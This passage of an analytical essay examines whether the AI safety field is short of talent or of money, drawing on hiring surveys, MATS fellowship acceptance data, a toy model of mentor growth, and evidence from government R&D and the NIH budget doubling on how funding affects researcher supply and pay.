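The 2018 medians, spread over three years, come to $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1 million a year for a senior one. If the junior hire earns $100,000 a year and the respondent took the saved salary into account, the hire's work is worth $250,000 a year, or 2.5 times the salary. That would make the organisation talent-constrained by Todd's definition. But Todd's ratio is about one additional person, and the survey question was about someone who had already proved a success.

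### How a high price can go with slow hiring

Readers soon asked why organisations that valued staff so highly were not hiring faster. 80,000 Hours replied on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2018, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on …*, and again in May 2019, in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* Its main point was that valuing a past hire is different from valuing a future one. The organisation has already found, tested and trained the past hire, while doing the same for the next one takes senior staff time and may not succeed. Open Philanthropy, for instance, often could not tell whether a research analyst would be a good fit until about two months into a trial in its offices.

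80,000 Hours gave an example with invented numbers. Managing a new hire takes a tenth of a manager's time, and the organisation values that tenth at $100,000 a year. Candidate A would produce work worth $150,000 a year, B $110,000 and C $100,000. Subtracting the value of the manager's time leaves $50,000 for A, $10,000 for B and nothing for C. A's work is worth only 36 per cent more than B's, but hiring A would add five times as much value.

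Suppose the organisation has hired A, and that a new hiring round would take a month of senior staff time, worth another $100,000.

1. Over three years A adds $150,000, so the organisation wants at least that much to give A up and leave the post empty.
2. A new round that ended with the appointment of B would bring in $30,000 over three years. After the cost of the round, the organisation would be $70,000 worse off.
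3. A round that was certain to find a second A would be worthwhile, with a gain of $50,000. If only one round in three found such a person and the others found nobody, the average return would be $50,000, which is half the cost of the round.

So the organisation can put a high price on A and still be right to reject B and C and not to advertise, even though B and C would each do at least two-thirds as much work as A. The price of A alone does not show how good the runner-up was. The question did not mention a replacement, and a respondent who imagined the post staying empty would have named the same sum however good the next candidate was.

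Small organisations have further reasons to hire slowly, and most organisations in the survey had fewer than 30 staff. One bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. If an organisation can absorb only a few new people a year, it will also turn away reasonable applicants because others were better.

The price also depends on how much the organisation naming it values money. If an organisation can raise funds whenever it likes, an extra dollar might be worth only ten cents to it. It would then want $1.5 million for A instead of $150,000, though A's work is the same. 80,000 Hours thought this might explain some of the answers, which would make those answers very poor evidence of the value of staff. A donation would do more good at an organisation that needs the money more.

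The answers may also be wrong, which 80,000 Hours considered fairly likely. Most people spent only a couple of minutes on them, and some may have remembered the previous year's results. Respondents could picture a colleague's absence more easily than everything $3 million would pay for, which may have inflated their answers. Leaders also had a reason to give lower figures, since naming a huge one would tell donors that their gifts hardly matter. For some organisations, the sums are plausible. GiveWell had about 25 staff and directed around $100 million a year to charities, so someone who improved its recommendations by a few per cent could be worth millions over three years. AI safety research has no comparable total on which to base such a calculation.

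One forum commenter objected that this defence undermined the career advice. If hiring takes so much of managers' time, the commenter argued, people should be more willing to earn to give, because a donation takes up none. 80,000 Hours replied that a donation spent on hiring somebody else takes up that time too. The commenter answered that donations also pay for higher salaries, advertising and grants to other groups. Each is right about some uses of the money, but 80,000 Hours' reply applies only to organisations that would hire more people if they had more money, and the original question was why organisations were hiring slowly.

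The staff member who wrote the question said in the same discussion that its framing was "probably a mistake". He had asked about past hires because he thought people could judge them more reliably than future ones. By May 2019, 80,000 Hours was advising job seekers, employers and funders not to rely on the exact figures. It still took the answers as evidence that leaders thought recent hires were very valuable, plausibly worth more than a six-figure donation each year.

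A later survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, did ask about the second choice in a typical hiring round. Its respondents were 25 people at a meeting of organisations that support effective altruism. On average, they would have wanted about $89,000 to take their second choice for a junior post instead of their first, and $272,000 to leave the post empty. For a senior post the sums were $455,000 and $1.45 million. On these averages, the second choice was worth about two-thirds as much as the first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the very best applicant is worth having. The median value of a second-choice junior, however, was $95,000, which may be no more than the cost of employing one. The same organisations said they could use another $86 million within a year before each extra dollar did less than half as much good as their current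 spending. The respondents were not a sample of AI safety employers, and some found the questions too difficult.

### The 2026 summit

The most recent survey is about existential risk, particularly AI safety. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed the people who were going to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. According to the write-up, attendees broadly agreed that "Talent, not funding, is currently the binding constraint on the AI safety field."

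The sentence comes from the organisers' summary of themes in memos that attendees wrote for the event. No survey question covered it, so there is no count of how many people agreed or disagreed. If "binding" is meant strictly, the claim is also stronger than the earlier ratings support.

Respondents could choose up to three areas of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by about nine of the 58 people who answered (15 per cent). The rest may have thought it important but believed that it already had a good share. Because "resources" covers both people and money, the answers cannot show which is scarcer, but they fit badly with the view that the field has enough money and just needs more technical researchers.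 One respondent wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could found and lead organisations, and thought that most existing fellowships served as internship programmes for AI companies. A reader of the results asked which talents the summary meant, which it does not specify.

People also argued about the sample here. One critic wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because of their shared views, recommended memos by the most central members of that group, polled the guests and presented the result as agreement among leaders. The critic estimated that the group accounted for perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter named five other schools of thought, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. One attendee thought about half of those five were decently represented.

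An organiser accepted that the description of the guests was fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the reading list had swayed them much. Many had probably completed the survey before they saw the memos or the full agenda. After the first few recommendations, attendees' votes decided which memos were prominent, and some of the organisers' initial choices did poorly. The organiser's main impression was that opinions varied widely. This is a reasonable defence of the survey answers, but a much weaker defence of the sentence about talent, which came from the memos and so depended on who had been invited and who chose to write.

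### What a better survey would ask

A survey of AI safety organisations should ask about one kind of job at a time, at a stated salary, and about the next hire instead of the last one. It should also ask what the second-choice candidate would have been worth, and what the organisation would do with an extra $1 million.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours drafted a question in which a genie offers an employer either a new applicant or a sum of money to be divided among any organisations or people the employer chooses. The applicant is better than the next-best candidate by the same percentage as the employer's last successful hire appeared to be before being appointed. The employer names the sum that would make the two offers equally good. This fixes two faults in the old question, because the applicant has not yet proved successful and the money can go wherever it is most useful.

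Respondents would have less to imagine if a survey asked what their organisations had done. It could ask how long each vacancy stayed open and whether any good candidates declined because of the pay. It could also ask how many applicants met the standard but received no offer, and whether the organisation lacked the money for a salary or a manager to supervise them. The survey should also go to groups that funders had rejected and to founders whose projects had closed, and its results should separate AI safety from other causes.

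The questions can only become so precise. 80,000 Hours noted that a more elaborate question is harder to answer by intuition, and respondents to the 2024 survey struggled even with the simplified versions after being given half an hour. After the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours had considered interviewing fewer people at length instead, and going over their answers until it was clear what they meant.

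## If people were scarce, why were so many applicants rejected?

In 2018, more than a hundred people with very strong CVs who also seemed to share Open Philanthropy's aims applied to be research analysts there, and it hired five. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019), Muehlhauser thought the pool was strong but that his employer's ability to "assess and deploy" it was weak. Much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so it had no finished examples to show newcomers, and he expected that complete training materials could take years to write.

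One of the people it turned down, probably in the same round, gave an account of the year under a pseudonym. The writer of *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In twelve months the writer tried for 20 positions, dropped out of three and got no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The writer sometimes felt that people in the movement were saying they badly needed recruits and then, 20 applications later, "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." (Nobody had literally said this, as the writer admitted.)

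Few of the 20 positions were in AI safety. Luck also played some part. A commenter who had failed the same Open Philanthropy work test as the writer spent about 100 hours on applications in 2018 and got a place on a research scheme at FHI, which had rejected the writer.

### Fellowship places in 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, puts the acceptance rate of many research fellowships below 3 per cent. Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts about 3 per cent of applicants. The review also projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026, and notes that many programmes take fewer people than they have room for.

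The best-known programme is MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. Its co-director Ryan Kidd, discussing his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), said MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, or 5.7 per cent. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant to the preceding winter programme logged 22 hours on one unsuccessful application, 13 of them on questions for particular research groups.

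These rates exaggerate how hard it is to get in somewhere, because people apply to several programmes and reapply. About 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* If every fellowship accepted 3 per cent of applications, the 2,000 to 2,500 places would imply 67,000 to 83,000 applications. If each person made five, 13,000 to 17,000 people would be applying, and about 15 per cent of them would get a place.

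Getting a job after a fellowship may be harder. McAleese's headcounts imply that the field added about 230 people a year between 2022 and 2025, roughly a tenth of the number of fellows expected in 2026. The comparison is rough, since some people do several fellowships and his counts miss many university researchers. MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its earlier alumni work in the field, but it is unusually prestigious, and the other programmes probably cannot all match that rate unless the number of jobs grows much faster.

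### Five explanations

People in the field have explained the rejections in several ways, and each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Ability varies so widely that a second choice is worth far less | Employers leave places empty even when they have supervisors to spare, and stricter selection brings clearly better recruits |
| Organisations lack mentors and managers | Employers turn away people they would like to have, and compete for anyone who can supervise |
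| Jobs need knowledge of the field that outsiders cannot show | Insiders' references count for more than credentials, and jobs that need no such knowledge are easier to fill |
| Selection is noisy | Application scores barely predict later performance |
| There are too few organisations | New organisations fill quickly with good people whom others turned away |

Several explanations for the rejections could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. More training places will achieve little if applicants lack the ability. If there are too few supervisors, more places will help only when they eventually produce supervisors.

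### Ability and noise in the MATS data

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared information from applications with the ratings that mentors later gave fellows, in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. The application information accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. MATS's analysts concluded that it could probably identify people who were unlikely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth was "largely guesswork". A standard coding test helped to predict who got in but had almost no correlation with the ratings (MATS, 2026).

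This is good evidence of noise, though weaker than it looks. Only applicants who got in were rated. If MATS used the coding test to screen out weak programmers, those who remained would differ little in programming ability, and the test would seem useless even if it had worked. Height predicts little about performance among professional basketball players for the same reason. Mentors also seem to have rated fellows on a general impression, since their scores for four separate qualities rose and fell together.

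The data give less support to the idea that ability varies enormously. If it did, and MATS could recognise it, stricter selection should have produced better fellows. But mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts. Kidd had said that mentors' ratings were rising consistently, while a critic replying to his post thought the typical fellow was getting worse. Neither trend appears in these cohorts, although mentors may be rating fellows relative to one another, which could hide a change in quality. In summer 2026, 63 of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked as people they might take ended up on the waiting list. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) describes a summer fellowship that accepted 31 of 631 applicants, more than it had planned, because the applications were so good.

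The unfilled fellowship places, by contrast, are what one would expect if programmes saw a steep drop in applicant quality below their cut-off. But a programme that believes in such a drop will leave places empty whether or not the drop exists, and the MATS results suggest that nobody can measure it well. In Rethink Priorities' survey, organisations valued their second choice at about two-thirds of their first, which also suggests a more gradual decline. None of this evidence covers people who can set a research direction for others, whose ability may well vary far more.

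### Knowledge of the field

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They relied above all on a reference from someone they knew who had worked directly with the candidate. They had little use for ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". In MATS's selection data, too, a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted admission better than any other type of reference.

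Open Philanthropy had a similar experience in 2018. Of the 58 applicants who did best on its work tests, 90 per cent had heard of the job through several sources in its existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach. Muehlhauser conceded that one of the tests may have unduly rewarded familiarity with particular ideas. Applicants from those networks may therefore have done well partly because people in the same networks wrote the questions.

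According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can typically hire outsiders for operations jobs in finance and legal work, where knowledge of AI safety matters little. They struggle to fill operations posts in programme management and fieldbuilding, where it matters a great deal. Many of these openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

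Readers of the review disputed its author's claim that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety and effective altruism communities. When one commenter questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but that employers have no obvious place to find them. Another commenter still disagreed, pointing out that environmental, labour and religious movements have been recruiting and organising people for decades, and that many of their networks are on LinkedIn. If that is right, employers could reduce the shortage by searching those networks, without waiting for anyone to retrain.

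### Senior researchers, managers and operations leaders

The interviews best support the view that organisations lack supervisors. Interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the same preference for people who can "hit the ground running". The shortage isn't new. MATS conducted 31 interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) and found that growing organisations of 10 to 30 staff particularly wanted people who could manage and communicate.

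Fellowships solve only part of the problem. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or did well only under close supervision. AI tools are also raising the standard for applicants. Juniors often accept badly designed AI-written programs that senior engineers would catch, and someone else has to rewrite them. Interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A few larger organisations had supervisors to spare but could not get permission for more posts.

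MATS wrote up these interviews as general impressions, without counting how many people held each view. It also trains researchers and asks for donations to fund this, which gives it a reason to emphasise shortages. But Muehlhauser, who had no programme to promote, gave much the same explanation.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* goes through the field by role, and the shortages differ a good deal.

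| Work | Supply of people, as of spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical research | Many able juniors, but too few senior researchers and research managers |
| AI security | Nearly half of AI companies' posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills, and few programmes teach them |
| Policy | 15 to 20 fellowships with perhaps several hundred fellows a year; employers seem to want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge |
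| Operations and fieldbuilding | Hard to fill, especially heads of operations and chiefs of staff |
| Leading and founding organisations | Anecdotes of a shortage, but no solid evidence of too few founders |

It also finds too few grantmakers. An organisation without a head of operations may be unable to take on several more researchers. Employers want experienced people who share their aims, but mostly find junior people who share them or senior people who don't. Research managers, who help researchers plan their work and keep it moving, need not be outstanding researchers. But the fellowships select mainly for research skill, so people suited to management have few ways into the field.

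The review's author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on posts by MATS and by Coefficient Giving's staff. The evidence on policy jobs is especially thin, because the author found almost no recent public information on what policy organisations need.

### A model of mentor growth

A shortage of mentors is unusual because mentors train their own successors. An invented example shows how slowly this can work. A field starts with 100 mentors. Each trains two juniors a year, and one junior in ten becomes a mentor three years later. Nobody leaves or joins from outside. Then

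mentors next year = mentors this year + 0.2 × mentors two years ago

where 0.2 is two juniors multiplied by one in ten. If no juniors were already in training at the start, the field still has 100 mentors after two years. It has 120 after three, 160 after five and about 323 after ten. The yearly growth rate, g, settles where (1 + g)³ = (1 + g)² + 0.2, which gives about 15 per cent.

The field has enough mentors to train 200 juniors in its first year. If a donor offered to pay for 1,000, the field would still train only 200, because the other 800 would have no mentor. Better applicants would not raise that number either, though a larger share of them might later become mentors.

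| Change to the model | Long-run growth in mentors per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Money for any number of extra juniors | 15% |
| Juniors become mentors after two years instead of three | 17% |
| One junior in five becomes a mentor | 25% |
| Each mentor trains four juniors, and one in ten still becomes a mentor | 25% |
| Each mentor trains four juniors, but only one in twenty becomes a mentor | 15% |
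| A tenth of mentors leave each year | 7% |

Doubling the number of juniors per mentor works only if the training stays as good. Research managers could make that possible by taking over planning and routine problems, which is the best argument for hiring more of them. Keeping existing mentors matters about as much. Losing one in ten each year, for instance to jobs that involve no mentoring, halves the growth rate.

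The field could also recruit experienced people from elsewhere, who could start training juniors at once. Adding ten of these mentors a year would bring the total after ten years to about 487 instead of 323. The growth rate would eventually return to 15 per cent, because ten people are a smaller share of a larger field.

AI safety has grown much faster than in the model. McAleese's headcounts rose by about 40 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. *Building the field of AI safety* puts the growth at 3,000 per cent over eight years, or more than 50 per cent a year. The number of mentors at MATS has risen even faster, according to its programme pages (*Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*) and Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

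| MATS programme | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

MATS cannot have trained most of these mentors. If one in ten fellows became mentors, the 31 fellows of 2022 would have produced three. Most must have been researchers already working at companies, universities and non-profits, and MATS can keep recruiting this way only while there are more of them to ask. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and only 57 took part, and for the following winter MATS accepted 27 per cent of those who applied. MATS therefore has plenty of volunteers but too few it considers good enough, so the puzzle about applicants also applies to mentors.

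A fellow also needs less from a mentor than an employee needs from a manager. MATS promises its fellows at least one hour a week with a mentor, and its own research managers provide much of the other support. In an earlier MATS alumni survey, 82 per cent rated their fellow participants as a major source of value, and 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. Mentors with very little time were generally less useful. The lower demand on mentors may be why fellowships have expanded so quickly while employers still lack the managers to hire the people who complete them. Kidd estimated that applications from mentors were growing by 50 per cent a year and the number of employed researchers by only 25 per cent.

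### The case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that the field needed more employers. He had recently founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and believed that the applicants it was rejecting could staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that there were two suitable people for every available place if he counted those who could contribute within a month, and 20 if he counted those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He had no firm method for these numbers and warned that, as a founder, he was bound to be biased.

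His answer to the shortage of mentors was that people learn to mentor by doing it. Many experienced researchers had jobs at large companies and little reason to supervise newcomers, while some fairly junior people had already managed teams in other industries. He suggested that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year of research. If a group failed, little would be lost, because most of its members would otherwise not have been working on AI safety. In terms of the model, new organisations let more juniors become mentors, and sooner.

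Kidd later blamed the field for giving researchers more status and better pay than founders, and its funders for sometimes holding young organisations back on purpose. Would-be founders also lack a recognised route, he told Jacob Haimes on a podcast. A researcher can publish a good paper and get a reference from a leading figure, but for founders "it is not at all clear". He also recalled that in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, many newcomers moved to the San Francisco Bay Area but very few found jobs.

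A critic of Kidd's post replied that existing organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could take in many people, so the field did not need founders to grow. The critic worried more about quality. A bad start-up usually runs out of customers, but nothing comparable stops a safety organisation that does useless research, so its founder needs unusually good judgement. Without it, the critic thought, young founders would probably end up making training material for AI companies. Kidd answered that he knew of two start-ups doing this, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety.

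Some new organisations have clearly succeeded. Hobbhahn went through MATS and now mentors there, and MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. According to *Applying to MATS*, about a tenth of the programme's alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams, more than 30 in all. But nobody seems to have published how many new safety organisations survive, or how many founders with a sound plan cannot get support. A new organisation also needs a research leader and, before long, someone to run operations. It can give people a chance to grow into these roles, but it also competes for those who can already do them.

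### The applicants' reply

Many applicants reason more simply that an employer who turns away qualified people is not short of talent. The 2019 account persuaded at least one other job seeker, who had been trying to find out which skills were scarce in order to learn them. They write in *Is EA bottlenecked* that the account and the articles it led to changed their view completely.

By Todd's definition, the applicants are right that people were not scarce for the jobs they applied for. Open Philanthropy could not use most of the hundred strong candidates it had in 2018, so one more would have added very little. It did lack people who could train analysts and decide what they should work on, and the applicants are wrong only if they deny that shortage too.

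Applicants still have good reason to object to how organisations describe the shortage. In its call for autumn 2026 fellows, MATS (2026) called AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, a few months after turning down about 94 per cent of its summer applicants. People who take this to mean that their own prospects are good may spend months on applications or give up other careers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests some cheap improvements. Programmes could tell applicants who met the standard that they were rejected only for lack of places. With the applicants' permission, they could also pass those names to other programmes, which could invite them straight to an interview.

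## Could higher pay have bought the missing researchers?

In 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey, the median respondent valued a senior colleague at about $1 million a year. Employers who believed that could have offered much higher salaries to attract more such people. Naik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, had already asked why such employers don't. He called an organisation talent-constrained if, to hire one outstanding person, it would give up enough money to pay several people at its current salaries. It could offer some of that money to the outstanding person. On this view, an organisation that can't hire at $100,000 and refuses to offer $200,000 is short of talent only at the salary it has chosen, and at a higher salary its shortage would be one of funding.

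Naik considered employers' possible excuses for not paying more. A small organisation may not have the money, but in that case he thought "talent-constrained" was the wrong description. The right people may not exist, but he found this unconvincing because able people decide where to apply partly from published salaries, so an employer offering modest pay may never hear from them. Some employers believe that the right people should be willing to work for little, and others fear that unequal pay will hurt morale. Finally, funders may dislike high salaries, so a charity that paid its chief executive $300,000 might lose donors, whatever the executive was worth. A reader who worked at a university found this last explanation persuasive, since some of his colleagues contributed vastly more than others for roughly the same pay.

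Low pay explains some vacancies better than others. Open Philanthropy rejected most of its hundred strong candidates in 2018, and they had applied at the salary on offer, so a higher salary would only have attracted more applicants. Pay can explain a vacancy when suitable people never apply, turn the job down or leave soon afterwards. AI safety organisations say they are missing people like this: experienced researchers, heads of operations and security engineers, most of whom already have good jobs elsewhere.

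### What one raise costs

Another commenter on Naik's post argued that an employer might hold salaries down even if it didn't care about fairness. Each salary is negotiated, and ends up somewhere between the least the employee would accept and the most the employer would pay. Once an organisation is known to have paid a high salary, similarly qualified staff can hold out for the same, so a generous offer to one person costs the organisation more than that person's salary.

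In the invented field from the first section, ten researchers earned $150,000 each and an eleventh was worth $700,000. Suppose that the eleventh will come only for $200,000, and that the other ten then get the same:

yearly cost = $200,000 + 10 × $50,000 = $700,000

Hiring the eleventh researcher would leave the field slightly worse off, because each dollar left in its fund becomes more valuable as the fund shrinks. If a salary of $170,000 were enough to attract the researcher, the full cost would be $370,000 and the field should pay it. Todd's ratio divides by salary alone, so at the old salary it is 4.7 even when the full cost of attracting a researcher makes the true figure about 1. An employer can therefore honestly report a severe shortage and still be right not to raise pay.

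This gives the employer a reason not to pay more, but it does not refute Naik, since a donor who covered the raises would get the field another researcher. A new organisation could also pay $200,000 without raising anyone else's salary, though other organisations might have to raise salaries once their staff heard about it.

### Skills, time and motives

Todd replied in 2015 that higher salaries "won't help significantly" in AI safety, since people take so long to acquire the skills. His essay for 80,000 Hours also pointed out that labour and capital are not perfect substitutes. In the invented field, replacing researchers with capital becomes more expensive per person as more of them are lost. If the field lost one of its ten researchers, it would need about $840,000 of extra computing and other resources to keep output the same. If it lost five, it would need about $12 million, or $2.4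 million for each.

A respondent to the 2017 leaders' survey wrote that raising salaries was "unlikely to be very helpful for attracting top talent". *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* quotes this response but argues that better pay often does help, and that many people in effective altruism confuse being willing to work for little with being suited to the job.

A reader of that essay argued that raises might fail because some people want a job for its mission or prestige, and would take it at 60 per cent of the market salary as readily as at 90 per cent. A raise from one to the other would then attract nobody new. The reply was that the effect of a raise probably depends on how close pay is to the market rate. If so, an organisation could try a small raise, see no better applicants and wrongly conclude that pay makes no difference.

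The worry about motives is strongest where employers can't easily judge the work, which Todd had argued was true of research on catastrophic risk. Employers can more easily judge the work of an accountant or a security engineer, so they have less reason to use low pay as a test of commitment.

### Government research money and scientists' wages

Governments have run something like this experiment on a much larger scale. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, started from the fact that spending on researchers is their number multiplied by their average wage:

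E = N × w

An increase in E can therefore fund more researchers, higher wages or both. The split depends on how many people enter the field when pay rises. The table shows the split when the salary budget doubles.

| Increase in researchers for each 1% rise in pay | Pay rises by | Researchers rise by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None |
| 0.5% | 59% | 26% |
| 1% | 41% | 41% |
| 3% | 19% | 68% |

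Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that American research was near the top of this table. He compared federal research spending with the wages of scientific workers in a large household survey. According to Romer's account of the paper, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of national income in the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, and Goolsbee estimated that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, reported no such gains for mining, civil and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence. This makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising everywhere.

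Postrel wrote that most of the money had gone into higher salaries. Goolsbee himself wrote more cautiously that a "significant fraction" had, and that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. The true effect would then be about two-thirds to three-quarters of the estimate, so even on his figures government money bought a good deal of extra research. He also found that the government had bid up wages for employers outside the programme, such as computer manufacturers, who had to pay their electrical engineers more.

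Later work found a better return. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence research budgets across rich countries and found that a 10 per cent rise in public research spending led to 4.3 per cent more private research spending, according to a summary by ITIF (2019), a technology think tank. Some of that increase could again have been higher wages, but research employment rose as well, according to the study's abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*.

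The two results conflict less than they seem to. Goolsbee studied how spending changed the wages of whole professions. Moretti and colleagues studied industries and firms, which can hire researchers from one another. They also related private research to earlier government spending, so people had time to move or train.

The results look even better over longer periods. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) classified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five large US agencies, and estimated returns of 140 to 210 per cent on research outside defence. But a 1 per cent rise in the stock of federally funded research was followed by a 0.2 per cent rise in national productivity only after 8 to 15 years, according to Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. Many people in AI safety expect the most important decisions about AI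 to come sooner than that.

Romer thought the slow response was partly the universities' fault. Among white American students, 21 per cent entered university planning to take a degree in natural science or engineering, but only 13 per cent graduated with one. When demand rose, universities with a fixed number of science teachers could keep courses hard and classes small. Immigration filled much of the gap. Between 1986 and 1995, yearly doctorates in these subjects rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 among US citizens and from 4,500 to 9,000 among non-citizens. Romer concluded that the government should pay for training directly instead of raising demand and waiting. AI safety funders have done something similar with fellowships.

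### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the effects in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* The increase was 76 per cent after adjusting for general inflation and 66 per cent after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research. Those prices had therefore risen only about 6 per cent more than prices in general, so most of the new money did not go to higher prices.

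It did not simply pay for more projects, either. The table shows applications for new projects under the NIH's standard grant to individual researchers.

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | $217,000 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | $345,000 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | $360,000 |

Between 1997 and 2003 the number of awards rose by 30 per cent and their average size by 59 per cent. Laboratory heads used the larger grants to hire more junior staff. The number of postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorate) rose by 18 per cent during the doubling, but the number of people leading projects barely changed, according to Freeman and Van Reenen's figures.

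Then the money stopped growing. By 2007 inflation had cut the budget's value by about 11 per cent, and the young scientists trained in the boom were competing for grants. In 2006 the NIH received 50 per cent more applications than in 1997 but made only 4 per cent more new awards. Researchers protected themselves by applying more often. Successful applicants had made an average of 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The extra applications took time from research and gave reviewers more to read.

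*Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that the doubling raised biomedical scientists' wages relative to those in other careers, and that a 1 per cent rise in wages went with about 3.4 per cent more students starting doctorates. The response was strong, but students reacted to current wages without foreseeing the market they would graduate into. A doctorate often takes six years or more, so many finished just as funding stagnated. In the meantime, laboratories filled most of their extra postdoc places with researchers from abroad.

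The same paper shows why a large profession grows slowly at first, even when higher pay attracts many more students. About 20,400 people a year started biomedical doctorates, and there were about 280,000 biomedical jobs. A 5 per cent rise in wages would increase enrolment by 17 per cent, or about 3,500 students. Even if all of them finished, one year's extra students would enlarge the workforce by little more than 1 per cent.

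The evidence on scientific output is disappointing but inconclusive. Freeman and Van Reenen report that American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. They also cite a study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. It found that winning had only a small effect on later publications, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. But applicants who missed may have found money elsewhere, and nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling.

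*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compared changes among biomedical postdocs with changes among those in other fields, using data on 3,664 postdocs surveyed in 1995, 2001 or 2003. Biomedical postdocs stayed in their current posts about six months longer than they otherwise would have, with no significant change in papers per person. But permanent residents from abroad published about 44 per cent more without staying significantly longer.

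This study also has limits. It counted papers from the previous five years, some of which predated the extra money, and it did not measure their quality. Total output could also have risen because there were more postdocs, even if each published only as much as before. In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2023) calls the effects of the doubling mixed and would want any future doubling to include experiments and evaluation.

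Freeman and Van Reenen blame the speed of the increase and the NIH's failure to use it to improve young scientists' prospects. They assume that building five new laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of building one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of new researchers, adding 100 in one year causes 10,000 units of disruption, while adding 20 a year for five years causes 2,000. The slower path brings the benefits later but avoids training people for jobs that will not last.

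### A much smaller and younger field

Higher pay should add researchers faster in AI safety than in these cases, because the field is small, with about 600 technical researchers by McAleese's count, and can recruit from the much larger profession of machine learning. Goolsbee's physicists had to be hired from other physics jobs, brought from abroad or trained over several years. When AI safety hires a machine-learning researcher, another branch of computing loses one, but that loss doesn't concern AI safety's funders.

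Newcomers also enter AI safety faster than they entered biomedicine. American universities produced about 8,300 biomedical doctorates a year, 3 per cent of the number of biomedical jobs. AI safety fellowships, most of which last months, expect about twice as many fellows to finish in 2026 as there were people in the whole field in 2025. For juniors, AI safety could therefore be near the bottom row of the wage table, where extra money mostly pays for more people, but the field isn't short of juniors.

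The comparison with Goolsbee's physicists fits senior safety researchers better. It takes years to build a record of leading work on safety, so their number is almost fixed for a few years. If two safety organisations bid for the same person, the salary goes up but the field gains no one. Higher pay helps the whole field when it brings in an experienced person from outside or keeps one who would have left. Keeping people may be the better use of the money, because in the earlier model of mentors, losing one in ten each year halved the field's growth.

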